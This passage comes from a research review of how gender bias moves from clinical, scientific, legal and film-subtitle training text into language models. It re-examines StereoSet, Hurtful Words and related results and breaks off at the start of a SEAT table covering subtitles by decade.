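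The swap has to change as little else as possible. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive pretraining, flipped individual pronouns and checked that the token count and everything else in the corpus stayed the same. It also tested the models on four unrelated skills and discarded a comparison if two or more got worse. Swapping names and nouns as well as pronouns is harder to do cleanly. "Her" may have to become "his" or "him", and some swapped sentences, such as one about a man giving birth, will be false or odd. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, warn that such text may fit poorly with how people write and can reduce a model's language ability.

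Swapping also exchanges the frequencies of "he" and "she", so frequency alone could reverse the raw pronoun probabilities, and the prior correction is needed here too. The swap also reverses facts along with stereotypes. If most nurses in a hospital's notes really are women, the swapped notes will describe mostly male nurses. A reversal in the model's score will then show that the model learned the association, but not that the association was unfair.

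### Agreement word by word

An average score can rise for many reasons, but it is much harder to explain away a match between the particular words that lean male in the corpus and the particular words that moved towards men in the model. To look for one, a researcher first measures the lean of each test word in the corpus. The counting measure that Valentini and colleagues compared with word vectors is suitable. With its sign turned so that positive means male, it is

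$$g(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{near male words})}{P(w\mid\text{near female words})}$$

If "surgeon" makes up 30 of every 10,000 words near male terms and 10 of every 10,000 near female terms, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm, *g*, is about 1.1. The researcher checks whether the model's associations shifted further towards men during training for words with a higher *g*. A drift that affects all words equally cannot produce such a correlation.

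Yahia and colleagues ran a related test on left-to-right models and their original training text. For each benchmark item, they counted how often the group word occurred within 40 words of the stereotyped term and of its alternative, and used the counts to measure which term was more strongly linked to the group. They then compared this measure with the model's preference on the same item, after removing the effects of word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no agreement with the text, but from step 2,000 onwards the agreement was consistently positive. The test covered race, religion and other categories as well as gender, and they measured the models' preferences at each stage rather than changes caused by a new corpus, but the same calculation would work for continued pretraining.

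The test would be stricter if it included only words that occur a minimum number of times near gendered terms, because the measured lean of a rare word is noisy. Many words also lean the same way in nearly all English text. "Nurse", for example, will probably lean female in hospital notes, in newspapers and in the control corpus, so a model's associations could match those in the notes simply because it had learned more ordinary English. To rule this out, the researcher can subtract each word's lean in the control corpus from its lean in the domain corpus, and check whether the result predicts the difference between the two trained models.

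## Released medical, scientific and legal models compared with general ones

The easiest way to look for transfer is to download models that other people have trained and give them all the same test. This requires no training, whereas the *Hurtful Words* study built its own clinical model. But the researcher can't control the models' vocabulary, starting point or amount of training, and developers usually release only one trained copy of each.

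Robinson (2021), in *Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and four models trained on medical or scientific text. On the gender items, BERT scored 63, RoBERTa 73, and the other four between 54 and 58. Robinson concluded that the medical models were more biased than the general ones, and suggested that hospital records may contain more stereotyped language than the Wikipedia articles and books that BERT was trained on.

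That conclusion depends on Robinson's reading of the scale, in which 0 means high bias and 100 means little or none. On StereoSet's stereotype score, 50 is neutral and 100 is the most stereotyped result possible. If Robinson's figures are stereotype scores, the ranking is backwards.

### Which score Robinson reported

Robinson calls the figures "bias scores" without saying which of StereoSet's three scores they are. The description fits the combined score, for which 100 is the best result. BERT's gender figure can't confirm this, because its stereotype and combined scores for gender are close, but the two scores differ enough in the other categories to tell them apart. The table compares Robinson's figures for BERT with those of Nadeem and colleagues and those in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), who tested the same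 version of BERT.

| Scores for BERT | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson's "bias score" | 63.1 | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Stereotype score, Nadeem and colleagues | 61.5 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Stereotype score, Meade and colleagues | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| Combined score, Nadeem and colleagues | 63.6 | 73.3 | 71.9 |

Robinson's figures are within four points of both sets of stereotype scores. They are 20 points below the combined scores on race and 14 points below on religion.

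The decimals are also evidence that Robinson almost certainly reported stereotype scores, not combined scores. Every gender score in Robinson's results corresponds to a whole number of items out of 255: 161 for BERT (63.14%), 187 for RoBERTa (73.33%), 148 for SciBERT (58.04%), and 138 or 139 for the three clinical models. The religion scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 79. StereoSet has 1,026 gender items and its public part covers a quarter of its terms, so 255 is about the number of gender items one would expect. A plain percentage of items produces such fractions, but a combined score rarely would because it multiplies two percentages.

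On the correct scale, where 50 is neutral, RoBERTa has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, and the three clinical models are the closest to neutral. Robinson singled out one of them, CORe-clinical-outcome-BioBERT, for a poor race score of 46.5. That is 3.5 points from neutral, while RoBERTa's 58.2 is more than 8 points away. The ranking isn't completely reversed, since BERT, SciBERT and BioClinicalBERT have nearly the same race score. But the scores no longer provide evidence that hospital notes are more stereotyped than Wikipedia.

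The corrected ranking is also less precise than its decimals suggest. With 255 items, a score near 55 or 60 has a 95% margin of about six points either way. BioClinicalBERT's range is roughly 48 to 61, which includes 50, and SciBERT's range overlaps BERT's. The true margins are probably wider, because the items concern only about ten gender terms, such as "girl", and so are not independent. But all the models were tested on the same items, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than the separate margins imply.

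### Neutral scores from guessing

The scores also don't show that clinical text makes models fairer, which would be the opposite of Robinson's conclusion. A model that cannot make sense of the test sentences will score close to 50, just as an unbiased one will, and Robinson gives no language modelling scores that would distinguish the two.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model guesses at random on a fraction *r* of the items and behaves like BERT on the rest, where BERT's stereotype score is 63.1. Its score is then

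$$ss = 50r + 63.1(1-r)$$

BioClinicalBERT's score of 54.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.66. A model that guessed on two thirds of the items and was exactly as stereotyped as BERT on the rest would get the same score. Its language modelling score would also drop, from BERT's 82.5 to about 61, so reporting that score would have tested this explanation. A language modelling score near 80 would rule out crude guessing but not a subtler loss, in which the model still rejects "fish" as a description of girls but now predicts poorly when people write "soft" and when they write "determined".

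There is some evidence that clinical training makes a model worse at handling other text. BioClinicalBERT was made by training BioBERT further on hospital notes, and BioBERT is itself a version of BERT trained further on biomedical articles. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both models to classify interactions between chemicals and proteins in research abstracts. BioBERT scored 89.5 and BioClinicalBERT 88.3. The loss is small, but it may be larger on StereoSet, because its sentences about girls and housekeepers are presumably less like hospital notes than research abstracts are.

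Meade and colleagues found the same ambiguity with methods designed to reduce bias. Lower stereotype scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether a method had worked. One of their results serves as a rough control here. They trained BERT further on Wikipedia, randomly switching off more of the network during training, and its gender score went from 60.3 to 60.7. Extra training on familiar text therefore need not change the score much. The clinical models' lower scores are more likely related to the medical text, though the reason could be its gender associations or its distance from everyday English.

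### Galactica, where the language score is known

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) use StereoSet to compare a scientific model of the same name with two general models, OPT and a version of GPT-3. Unlike a masked language model, Galactica writes from left to right, and 83% of its training corpus of 106 billion tokens comes from research papers.

| Gender items | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | Combined score |
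|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 59.1 | 74.6 | 61.0 |
| OPT | 63.6 | 74.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 66.5 | 75.6 | 50.6 |

Guessing doesn't explain why Galactica's stereotype score (59.1) is lower than OPT's (63.6). To lower OPT's score that far by guessing alone, a model would have to guess on a third of the items, and its language modelling score would fall to about 66, whereas Galactica's language modelling score was slightly higher than OPT's. Judging by the smaller models that Yahia and colleagues tested, the 4.5-point difference is also larger than chance would usually produce between two copies of one model.

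So a model trained mostly on science can have weaker gender stereotypes without a general loss of language ability. It is less certain that the scientific text caused this, because Galactica and OPT also differ in size and in how they split text into tokens. If it did, the reason may be that papers on chemistry and computing contain little about what men and women are like, and so don't repeat the stereotypes. SciBERT's 58.0 looks similar to Galactica's score, but we can't tell whether the explanation is the same without SciBERT's language modelling score.

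### How the models differ

Robinson attributed the differences in bias to the source of the training text. The models differ in several other ways.

| Model | Gender score | Starting point | Vocabulary | Text used in training | Period of the text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.1 | Random weights | Its own, general | Books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | Up to 2018 | 110 million |
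| RoBERTa | 73.3 | Random weights | Its own, general | Books, Wikipedia, news, web pages | Up to 2019 | 125 million |
| SciBERT | 58.0 | Random weights | Its own, scientific | 1.14 million journal articles | Up to 2019 | As BERT |
| BioClinicalBERT | 54.5 | BioBERT | BERT's | All notes in MIMIC-III, a hospital database | 2001–2012 | As BERT |
| BioDischargeSummaryBERT | 54.1 | BioBERT | BERT's | Discharge summaries in MIMIC-III | 2001–2012 | As BERT |
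| CORe-clinical-outcome-BioBERT | 54.5 | BioBERT | BERT's | MIMIC-III, other clinical notes, case reports, articles on diseases | Mixed | As BERT |

The two general models, BERT and RoBERTa, are ten points apart, which is more than the distance between BERT and any of the medical models. Medical training doesn't explain that difference, so other training choices can produce a gap as large as the nine points between BERT and a clinical model.

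Robinson also left out BioBERT, the model that all three clinical models started from. BioClinicalBERT had two rounds of further training that BERT did not, first on biomedical articles and then on hospital notes, and the articles may have caused the whole gap between the two models' scores. The three clinical scores are also not independent evidence, because the models share that starting point and were trained on largely the same notes.

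### SciBERT's vocabulary

SciBERT has a vocabulary problem that the clinical models don't have. Its developers built a new vocabulary from scientific text and kept it the same size as BERT's, according to the summary in *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021). Scientific terms therefore take places that everyday words could have had. StereoSet's gender items contain many everyday words, and Nadeem and colleagues list "bossy", "rowdy", "burly" and "breadwinner" among the most characteristic. Journal articles seldom use such words, so SciBERT's vocabulary is more likely than BERT's to split them into pieces.

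Splitting matters because StereoSet averages the log-probabilities of the pieces. If a word has probability *P* as a whole and the vocabulary cuts it into *k* pieces with probabilities *p₁* to *pₖ*, then *P* is their product and the word's score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j=\log P^{1/k}$$

Because *P* is below 1, its square root is larger than *P*, so a word split into two pieces scores higher than an equally probable word in one piece. Suppose an invented item about a woman offers the stereotyped option "bossy", with a probability of 0.002, and the alternative "calm", with 0.010. If both are single pieces, "calm" scores higher. If the vocabulary splits "bossy" into "boss" and "##y", its score corresponds to the square root of 0.002, about 0.045, and "bossy" scores higher even though neither word's probability has changed.

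If the other option were split in two, the error would favour the anti-stereotype, so the net effect could be to raise or lower SciBERT's score. A researcher could check this with little work by rescoring both models on only the items whose options are single pieces in both vocabularies. SciBERT's score might still differ from BERT's because of the corpus, but word splitting would no longer contribute to the difference.

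### Legal models and crime words

*Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models* (Bozdag, Sevim and Koç, 2024) measured gender bias in BERT-based models for legal work, using templates built on crime words from an FBI database. These templates suit legal models better than StereoSet's sentences do. But men commit most recorded violent crime, so a model that associates "robbery" with "he" may have learned this difference in rates rather than a stereotype.

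Comparing a legal model with a general one on the same words removes only part of this difficulty. The true rates are the same for both models, but court judgments discuss robberies far more often than novels do. A legal model may therefore associate "robbery" more strongly with men because it has learned more accurately how often robbers are men.

Bozdag and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias of legal models by fine-tuning them on text from the European Court of Human Rights. They then ran the models on LexGLUE, a collection of legal language tasks, to check that they still understood legal text. They also proposed subtracting a penalty for gender bias from a model's performance score. The LexGLUE check improves on Robinson's design, but the experiment would need a control corpus, such as judgments from other courts, to provide any evidence about transfer.

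A result from a newer legal model makes that control more important. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) trained a masked model further on US court opinions and gave it fill-in-the-blank questions about legal terms. The larger version became the best of the models they compared on American crimes and legal terms, but it got worse on terms from the European Court of Human Rights. Conversely, a model trained on that court's judgments might get worse at American crime words, and this alone might move its bias score on templates made of those words towards neutral. LexGLUE might not reveal this loss, because it tests other skills.

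Sevim's (2023) master's thesis, *Analysis of gender bias in legal texts using natural language processing methods*, includes the same crime-word tests and also measures gender bias in static word vectors trained on legal documents from several countries. The bias in those vectors could be used as an estimate of the corpus's bias and compared, word by word, with the bias of a masked model trained on the same text.

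### New tests and new models in 2025 and 2026

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, compared BioClinicalBERT's predictions with the notes it was trained on. Soetan inserted patient descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentence templates taken from MIMIC-III and measured how each description changed the probability of words such as "agitated" and "refused", relative to a white male patient. Soetan then checked how often those words occur in notes about each group. In 21 of 32 significant results, the difference in the model's predictions was in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes. Soetan concluded that most of the bias arises in the model and is not inherited from its training text.

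The data are too thin to support that conclusion, at least for gender. Soetan reports word frequencies by race only, so the model's gender associations can't be compared with those in the notes. Only one of the listed results isolates gender, a lower probability of "refused" for white women than for white men (p = 0.043). Some frequencies also seem to rest on very few occurrences. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000, which suggests that most of these words appeared between one and three times. Without scores for BERT or BioBERT, we also can't rule out that an association that contradicts the notes was inherited from a different corpus during earlier training.

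In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) tested generative models on 958 French patient records. They removed the gendered wording and asked the models to guess each patient's gender from details such as occupation, marital status and tobacco use. Three models adapted to medicine had the same tendencies as the general models but slightly more bias, a difference in the direction Robinson had expected. On a subset of 100 records, two medical models from the Llama 3 family were compared with the general Llama 3.3. Med42 had stronger associations between occupation and gender, and OpenBioLLM had weaker ones. Adapting a model to medicine thus had no uniform effect even within one family, although Llama 3.3 was not the exact version from which the two started. None of these is a masked model.

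Developers have released new masked models for medicine and law, mostly based on ModernBERT, an updated BERT trained on two trillion tokens, but testing for gender stereotypes has lagged behind. Sounack and colleagues tested BioClinical ModernBERT on five medical tasks, none of them about gender. Stammbach and Henderson write that they did not investigate bias in their legal models and call it an important area for future work. The model card for Doctolib's *DoctoModernBERT-fr-base*, a French medical model trained from scratch, includes a warning about biases from its sources but no measurements. Part of that model's corpus is medical text that another language model rephrased, so a gender stereotype in the trained model could come from French medical writing or from the model that did the rephrasing.

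Some of the new releases would allow better comparisons than Robinson's six models did. Stammbach and Henderson trained two kinds of legal model on the same 13 billion words of US court opinions. One started from ModernBERT, and the other from random weights with a legal vocabulary. A difference in gender bias between them could not come from the court opinions, so it would show how much the starting weights and vocabulary matter. The vocabulary may matter little for legal text, since ModernBERT's tokenizer splits Supreme Court opinions into only 1.9% more tokens than the legal one does, but it could matter more for everyday words.

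Sounack and colleagues released two models whose comparison comes closer to testing the effect of the corpus itself. They first trained ModernBERT on a mixture of biomedical articles and clinical notes. They then trained one copy further on clinical notes alone, producing BioClinical ModernBERT, and another on biomedical articles alone. The two models have the same vocabulary, size and early training, so any difference in their gender associations comes from the last stage of training.

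That stage was longer for the biomedical copy, which trained on 50.7 billion tokens, than for the clinical copy, which went through 2.8 billion tokens of notes three times. Both had also seen the notes in the first stage, which would tend to make any difference between them smaller. More than 95% of the clinical text comes from MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, so even a clear result would mainly concern how doctors and nurses write at one hospital in Boston.

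## Hospital notes: stereotypes or true differences between patients

*Hurtful Words*, by Haoran Zhang, Amy Lu and colleagues, tests which gender associations a model picks up from hospital notes and whether they reflect real differences between patients. Zhang and colleagues scored the same model before and after training on the notes, whereas Robinson could only compare models that others had released.

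The researchers started from SciBERT and trained it further on MIMIC-III, which holds about two million notes on 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They dropped outpatient notes and replaced names and dates with special tokens. They also kept SciBERT's tokenizer, so differences in word splitting can't explain a change in the scores.

The test used templates written in the shorthand of real notes, such as "this is a 50 yo ____ with a hx of heroin addiction", where "yo" means years old and "hx" means history. The templates covered eight topics: heart disease, diabetes, hypertension, addiction, mental illness, pain relief, HIV and do-not-resuscitate orders. Each template had one prior-corrected log-probability score for male words and one for female words. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then compared the two sets of scores by ranking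 the differences between them by size and checking whether those in one direction outweighed those in the other.

### What a faithful copy would score

Imagine a model that has learned nothing about gender and illness except how many men and women in the notes have each condition. Let *P(m)* be the share of men among all patients and *P(m|c)* their share among patients with condition *c*, with *f* for women. By Bayes' rule, the model's log-probability bias score is

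$$\log\frac{P(m\mid c)}{P(m)}-\log\frac{P(f\mid c)}{P(f)}=\log\frac{P(c\mid m)}{P(c\mid f)}$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of the condition's rate in men to its rate in women. If a hospital has more male patients than female patients, that surplus cancels out.

Patients in MIMIC-III are 56% men and 44% women, according to *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2021). Men are 64.6% of the patients with HIV, so a model that exactly reproduced the proportions in the data would score log(64.6/35.4) − log(56/44), or about 0.36, for HIV. That male association would reflect who the patients were, without any stereotype. For hypertension, the same model would score about zero, because men are 55.8% of the patients with hypertension, almost exactly their share of all patients.

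### The scores before and after training

The table gives the male score minus the female score for each topic, next to the score that a faithful copy would get.

| Topic | Templates | Men among patients | Faithful copy | SciBERT | After training on notes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 3,600 | 64.6% | 0.36 | −0.19 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Heart disease | 18,000 | 58.7% | 0.11 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
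| Addiction | 2,048 | 57.4% | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pain relief | 480 | 56.9% | 0.04 | −0.83 | −0.18 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | 3,600 | 56.3% | 0.01 | −0.15 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| Hypertension | 10,800 | 55.8% | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Do-not-resuscitate orders | 256 | 51.9% | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Mental illness | 9,000 | 48.4% | −0.31 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

SciBERT leaned slightly female on seven topics, but the difference was significant (p < 0.01) only for heart disease and mental illness. After training on the notes, the model leaned male on every topic except pain relief, and all seven of these differences were significant. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the training had moved the model towards the majority gender in the notes.

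The direction fits that conclusion for most topics, but the size does not. A difference of 0.84 means naming hypertension multiplies the odds of a male word over a female one by about 2.3, although nothing in the patient counts would explain a change. Mental illness contradicts the conclusion even without correcting for the hospital's surplus of men. Most patients with a mental illness were women, yet the model moved from a female association to a male one.

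All eight topics shifted towards men by at least 0.60, which suggests a general drift in addition to anything the model learned about particular illnesses. The drift came mainly from the female words, whose scores fell on every topic. One possible cause is that naming any condition makes the clinical model favour male words, much as naming almost any character trait did for the original BERT in tests by Kurita and colleagues. Templates about strongly female topics, such as coughs or breast cancer, would have tested this, but the eight topics include none.

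The differences between topics are better evidence of transfer than the overall shift. HIV had the highest share of men and the largest shift, and mental illness had the lowest share and the smallest shift. Across the eight topics, the correlation between the share of men and the shift is 0.74. Without HIV it falls to 0.31, so the case for transfer depends largely on one illness.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the thousands of templates differ only in the patient's age or an abbreviation and so are not independent. SciBERT's largest difference, −0.83 for pain relief, was not significant with 480 templates, while −0.13 for heart disease was significant with 18,000. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the templates' vocabulary was probably rare in the scientific text SciBERT had seen, which could explain why it showed so few significant differences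 before training on the hospital notes. They report only one trained model, so the chance variation between runs is unknown.

The paper cites the method of Kurita and colleagues, which takes the prior from a sentence with the condition masked, but the paper's pseudocode seems to insert the condition first. If the code did the same, the paper's scores would not be comparable with those from a faithful implementation of the method.

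### Population, diagnosis, hospital and model

Zhang and colleagues single out hypertension as a possible unwanted association because it is about equally common in men and women. They cite Yoon, Fryar and Carroll (2015), *Hypertension Prevalence and Control Among Adults*, who found it in 30.0% of American men and 28.1% of women. A single population rate can show that a model's association differs from the population, but finding where the association came from requires rates from several points between the population and the model.

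In a newer survey, the US National Center for Health Statistics measured adults' blood pressure and asked whether a doctor had ever told them it was high, which separates having hypertension from having a diagnosis. *Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (2024) reports that 50.8% of men and 44.6% of women had hypertension. Of those with hypertension, 55.2% of the men and 63.6% of the women knew they had it. Multiplying these figures shows that about 28% of all men and 28% of all women knew they had hypertension.

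The appendix to *Hurtful Words* lists the hospital's billing diagnoses for 30,598 patient records, but its columns for men and women appear to be swapped. Men make up 56.07% of the records. Weighted by that share, the printed rates for coronary heart disease average 31.2%, but the stated overall rate is 32.7%. Switching the columns gives 32.7% and also reproduces the stated overall rate for hypertension. With the columns switched, 40.0% of the men and 42.4% of the women have a hypertension diagnosis.

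| Hypertension | Men | Women | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2011–2014 (140/90 or above, or on medication) | 30.0% | 28.1% | 0.07 |
| US adults, 2021–2023 (130/80 or above, or on medication) | 50.8% | 44.6% | 0.13 |
| The same adults, if a doctor had told them | 28.0% | 28.4% | −0.01 |
| MIMIC-III records with the billing diagnosis | 40.0% | 42.4% | −0.06 |
| SciBERT's score | | | −0.02 |
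| Score after training on the notes | | | 0.84 |

The gap between the second and third rows reflects diagnosis habits, including who goes to a doctor. The gap between diagnosed people in the population and patients in the hospital reflects sampling, or which people end up in the records. Both gaps are small here, and neither comes close to explaining a score of 0.84.

Sampling matters more for diabetes. HealthDay reports that 12.9% of American men and 9.7% of women had diagnosed diabetes in 2021–2023. In the Boston records, with the columns exchanged, 19.0% of the men and 18.7% of the women have diabetes without complications. The difference may arise because the survey is at least nine years newer than the notes, or because intensive care takes in an unusual selection of women, such as older ones. A model could therefore match the notes and be wrong about the population, or the reverse.

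The way staff write about patients could also affect what the model learns. Staff may mention a condition more often in a man's notes than in a woman's, even when both have the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues counted patients whose discharge notes mentioned a topic, whereas the model learned from every mention in several kinds of notes. Counting mentions near male and female words would show whether the writing adds to the difference. For the writing alone to explain the hypertension score, staff would have to mention the condition more than twice as often for each man as for each woman, which seems unlikely.

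*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted gender words within 100 words of disease names in online text. Female words appeared near HIV/AIDS more often than the real proportion of female patients would predict, and near rheumatoid arthritis less often. A model that reproduced these frequencies would misrepresent the proportion of female patients for both diseases.

The count also has to come from contexts like those in the test. Soetan counted words anywhere in the notes. This acknowledged limitation could by itself produce some of the contradictions the audit found between the model and the notes.

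A stereotype can enter through the diagnosis, the writing or the model. If the model links an illness to one gender only as strongly as the notes do, it has not exaggerated the link, but it may still repeat a prejudice of the doctors who wrote the notes. Detecting that prejudice requires a measure of illness that does not depend on doctors' judgment, such as a blood pressure reading or a standard questionnaire.

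### Gender gaps in 57 prediction tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested using the model's vectors to make predictions about hospital patients. They froze the clinical model's weights and fed its vectors, along with the patient's age and illness severity scores, into a small classifier. They tested 57 tasks. One was predicting death in hospital, and the other 56 came from 28 diagnosis tasks, each done once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note.

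They then compared the classifiers' recall and specificity for men and women. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, and specificity is the share of people without the condition that it correctly clears. They also compared how often the classifiers flagged each gender, whether rightly or wrongly.

| Measure | Tasks with a significant gap | Of these, higher for men | Gaps after debiasing | Of these, higher for men |
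|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Specificity | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Rate of flagging | 25 | 9 | 25 | 9 |

With 57 tasks, chance would produce about three significant gaps on each measure. After correction for the number of tests, 6 gaps remained significant in recall, 16 in specificity and 23 in the rate of flagging. Some tasks therefore have real gaps, but the eight-to-five split in recall is weak evidence of a general advantage for men.

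These results provide little evidence for or against transfer, because the comparison includes no classifiers built on SciBERT's vectors. The gaps could have been just as large before the model was trained on hospital notes. They could also come from the billing codes used as correct answers, or from real differences between patients. Zhang and colleagues suggest, for example, that women may more often have complex combinations of illnesses, which would make any single one harder to predict.

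The debiasing method was adversarial training. While the model learned from the notes, a second network predicted the patient's gender from the model's summary vector, and training adjusted the model to make those predictions fail. The number of recall gaps fell from 13 to 9, and the other two counts stayed the same.

The method left most of the information about gender in the vectors. A new classifier trained afterwards could still tell men's notes from women's. Its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, where 0.5 is guessing) fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. The remaining gaps therefore can't show whether gender associations in the vectors caused the unequal predictions.

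### Associations that match or conflict with medicine

Sogancioglu and colleagues distinguish accurate biases from conflicting ones. An accurate bias links a disease to the gender in which it is more common, for example, when the vector for "breast cancer" lies closer to female words. A conflicting bias is one that medical statistics do not support.

They tested ClinicalBERT, from the same family of hospital-note models as BioClinicalBERT, and BioWordVec, a set of static vectors for medical words. For each model, they computed a gender direction from male and female words and took the cosine between that direction and the vector of each medical term. They put the terms into plain sentences for ClinicalBERT because it needs context. These are some of the associations they found to conflict with medicine. Positive values indicate an association with female, and negative values with male.

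| Disorder | Medical statistics | ClinicalBERT | BioWordVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | More common in women | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | More common in men | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | About equal | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Bipolar disorder | About equal | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Schizophrenia | About equal | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The main example is depression, which ClinicalBERT links with men although women are more likely to have it. BioWordVec's value for depression is too close to zero to conflict much with that difference.

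The signs in the table need checking because principal component analysis, the method used to find the gender direction, does not fix which end of the line is positive. If the signs were reversed, both disorders with a known gender difference would match medical statistics. The paper's discussion adds to the doubt by describing depression as closer to women. But Sogancioglu and colleagues also report that "breast cancer" leaned female, which a reversed direction would not produce.

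A follow-up study supports the male association. Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, compared ClinicalBERT with the original BERT on words related to depression. The words leaned female in BERT (0.02) and male in ClinicalBERT (0.04). Sogancioglu and Kaya then trained classifiers to recognise depression in MIMIC-III notes, using 360 notes for training and 312 for testing, and tested every note with both male and female pronouns.

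With gendered pronouns removed from the training notes, any remaining preference had to come mostly from the vectors. The ClinicalBERT classifier missed fewer cases when the pronouns were male, at 0.62 times the miss rate for female pronouns. The BERT classifier favoured female pronouns, with a ratio of 0.76. A second type of classifier showed a weaker preference for male pronouns with ClinicalBERT, with a ratio of 0.92, and no difference with BERT. The sample is small, but the direction of the results agrees with the vectors.

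The change from BERT to ClinicalBERT may not come from the hospital notes. Some clinical models of this family were trained on biomedical articles before the notes. BioWordVec also associated the depression words more with men. The 2021 study described it as trained on the MIMIC-III notes, but the follow-up describes it as trained on biomedical articles. If the follow-up is right, the male association could come from the research literature.

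Training on text about mental health can also weaken a gender association. *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models* (2022) compared RoBERTa with Mental-RoBERTa, a version trained on such text. In sentences about mental health, the gap between the probabilities of male and female subjects was smaller in Mental-RoBERTa.

*Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) used a symptom questionnaire rather than doctors' diagnoses, and found depression in 16.0% of women and girls and 10.1% of men and boys aged 12 and over in the United States. A model that matched those rates would score about −0.46 on the log-probability scale, a strong female association. Among people with depression, 43.0% of women and 33.2% of men had received counselling or therapy, so the share of women might be higher in treatment records than among all people with depression.

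Neither study of depression reports how often it was recorded for men and for women in the MIMIC-III notes. Intensive care may have admitted relatively few women with depression, or staff may have recorded it less often for women. The model may also have shifted towards men regardless of what the notes contain about depression, as the *Hurtful Words* model did on mental illness after training on the same hospital's notes.

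## Film subtitles from the 1910s to the 2010s

Film subtitles cover more than a century, so researchers can use them to compare eras. With hospital notes from a single period, researchers cannot tell the habits of doctors from the general habits of the time. One common source is OpenSubtitles, which Lison and Tiedemann (2016) compiled from a large database of film and television subtitles.

In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data*, Bertsch, Oh and colleagues (2022) made FilmBERT by training BERT further on the whole collection, which they describe as subtitles from about 400,000 films, most of them apparently American. They also trained BERT separately on the films of each decade from the 1910s to the 2010s, producing eleven more models. They trained each of these until the error on the training text stopped falling, for at most 25 passes. The subtitles do not record the speaker's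 gender, so the models could learn mainly from what characters say about men and women.

The study's two measures seem to conflict. One suggests that training on film dialogue made BERT's treatment of gender slightly kinder, while the other suggests that it added stereotypes.

### Sentiment after gender terms

The first measure used templates such as "The lesbian person in a wheelchair feels ____". Each template had a gender term, a disability term, both or neither. Bertsch and colleagues put the words that each model predicted for the blank into a sentence with no identity terms, then used a program called TextBlob to rate that sentence from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

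| Identity terms in the template | Templates | BERT | FilmBERT | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −0.00267 | 0.00431 | 0.00698 | 0.13 |
| Disability | 168 | −0.00063 | −0.00027 | 0.00036 | 0.54 |
| Gender | 238 | −0.00214 | 0.00061 | 0.00275 | 0.00135 |
| Both | 2,856 | −0.00196 | −0.00001 | 0.00195 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

Bertsch and colleagues expected sentiment for gender to become more negative, but it rose, and the rise was statistically significant. The rise is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1. Its significance is probably overstated, because the 238 gender templates seem to combine just 17 terms with 14 verbs and so are not independent.

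The templates without identity terms serve as a control, and their average rose more than twice as much as the average for gender. That figure is very uncertain because there are only 14 such templates, but it gives no reason to attribute the rise for gender to anything BERT learned about gender from the films. The measure's gender terms also include "intersex" and "polygender", so it tests how the model treats a range of identities. It does not compare men with women or test whether the model links, say, careers with men.

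FilmBERT's predictions were mostly more neutral than BERT's. For "the intersex deaf person develops ____", BERT's suggestions included "autism" and "difficulties", while FilmBERT's included "easily", "somehow" and "himself". For all three kinds of template with identity terms, the average score moved closer to zero and the scores varied less, as one would expect if bland words had replaced emotional ones.

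Bertsch and colleagues suggest that identity terms are too rare in film dialogue for this method to work. Films show who a character is, so the other characters seldom need to say it. Training on such text may make BERT lose what it had learned about these terms, so they influence its predictions less. The researchers also failed to reproduce the pattern an earlier study had found in BERT itself, possibly because they used a smaller model and a less accurate sentiment program. They therefore relied on SEAT for the rest of the study.

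### SEAT scores by decade

SEAT has six gender tests, which compare how close male and female terms lie to two sets of attributes. The sets are career and family, mathematics and art, or science and art, and each pair is tested once with first names and once with general terms such as "woman" and "she". The table gives the effect sizes for all eleven models, with an average added for each decade. Positive values indicate an association in the stereotyped direction.

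| Training text | Career, terms | Career, names | Maths, terms | Maths, names | Science, terms | Science, names | Average |
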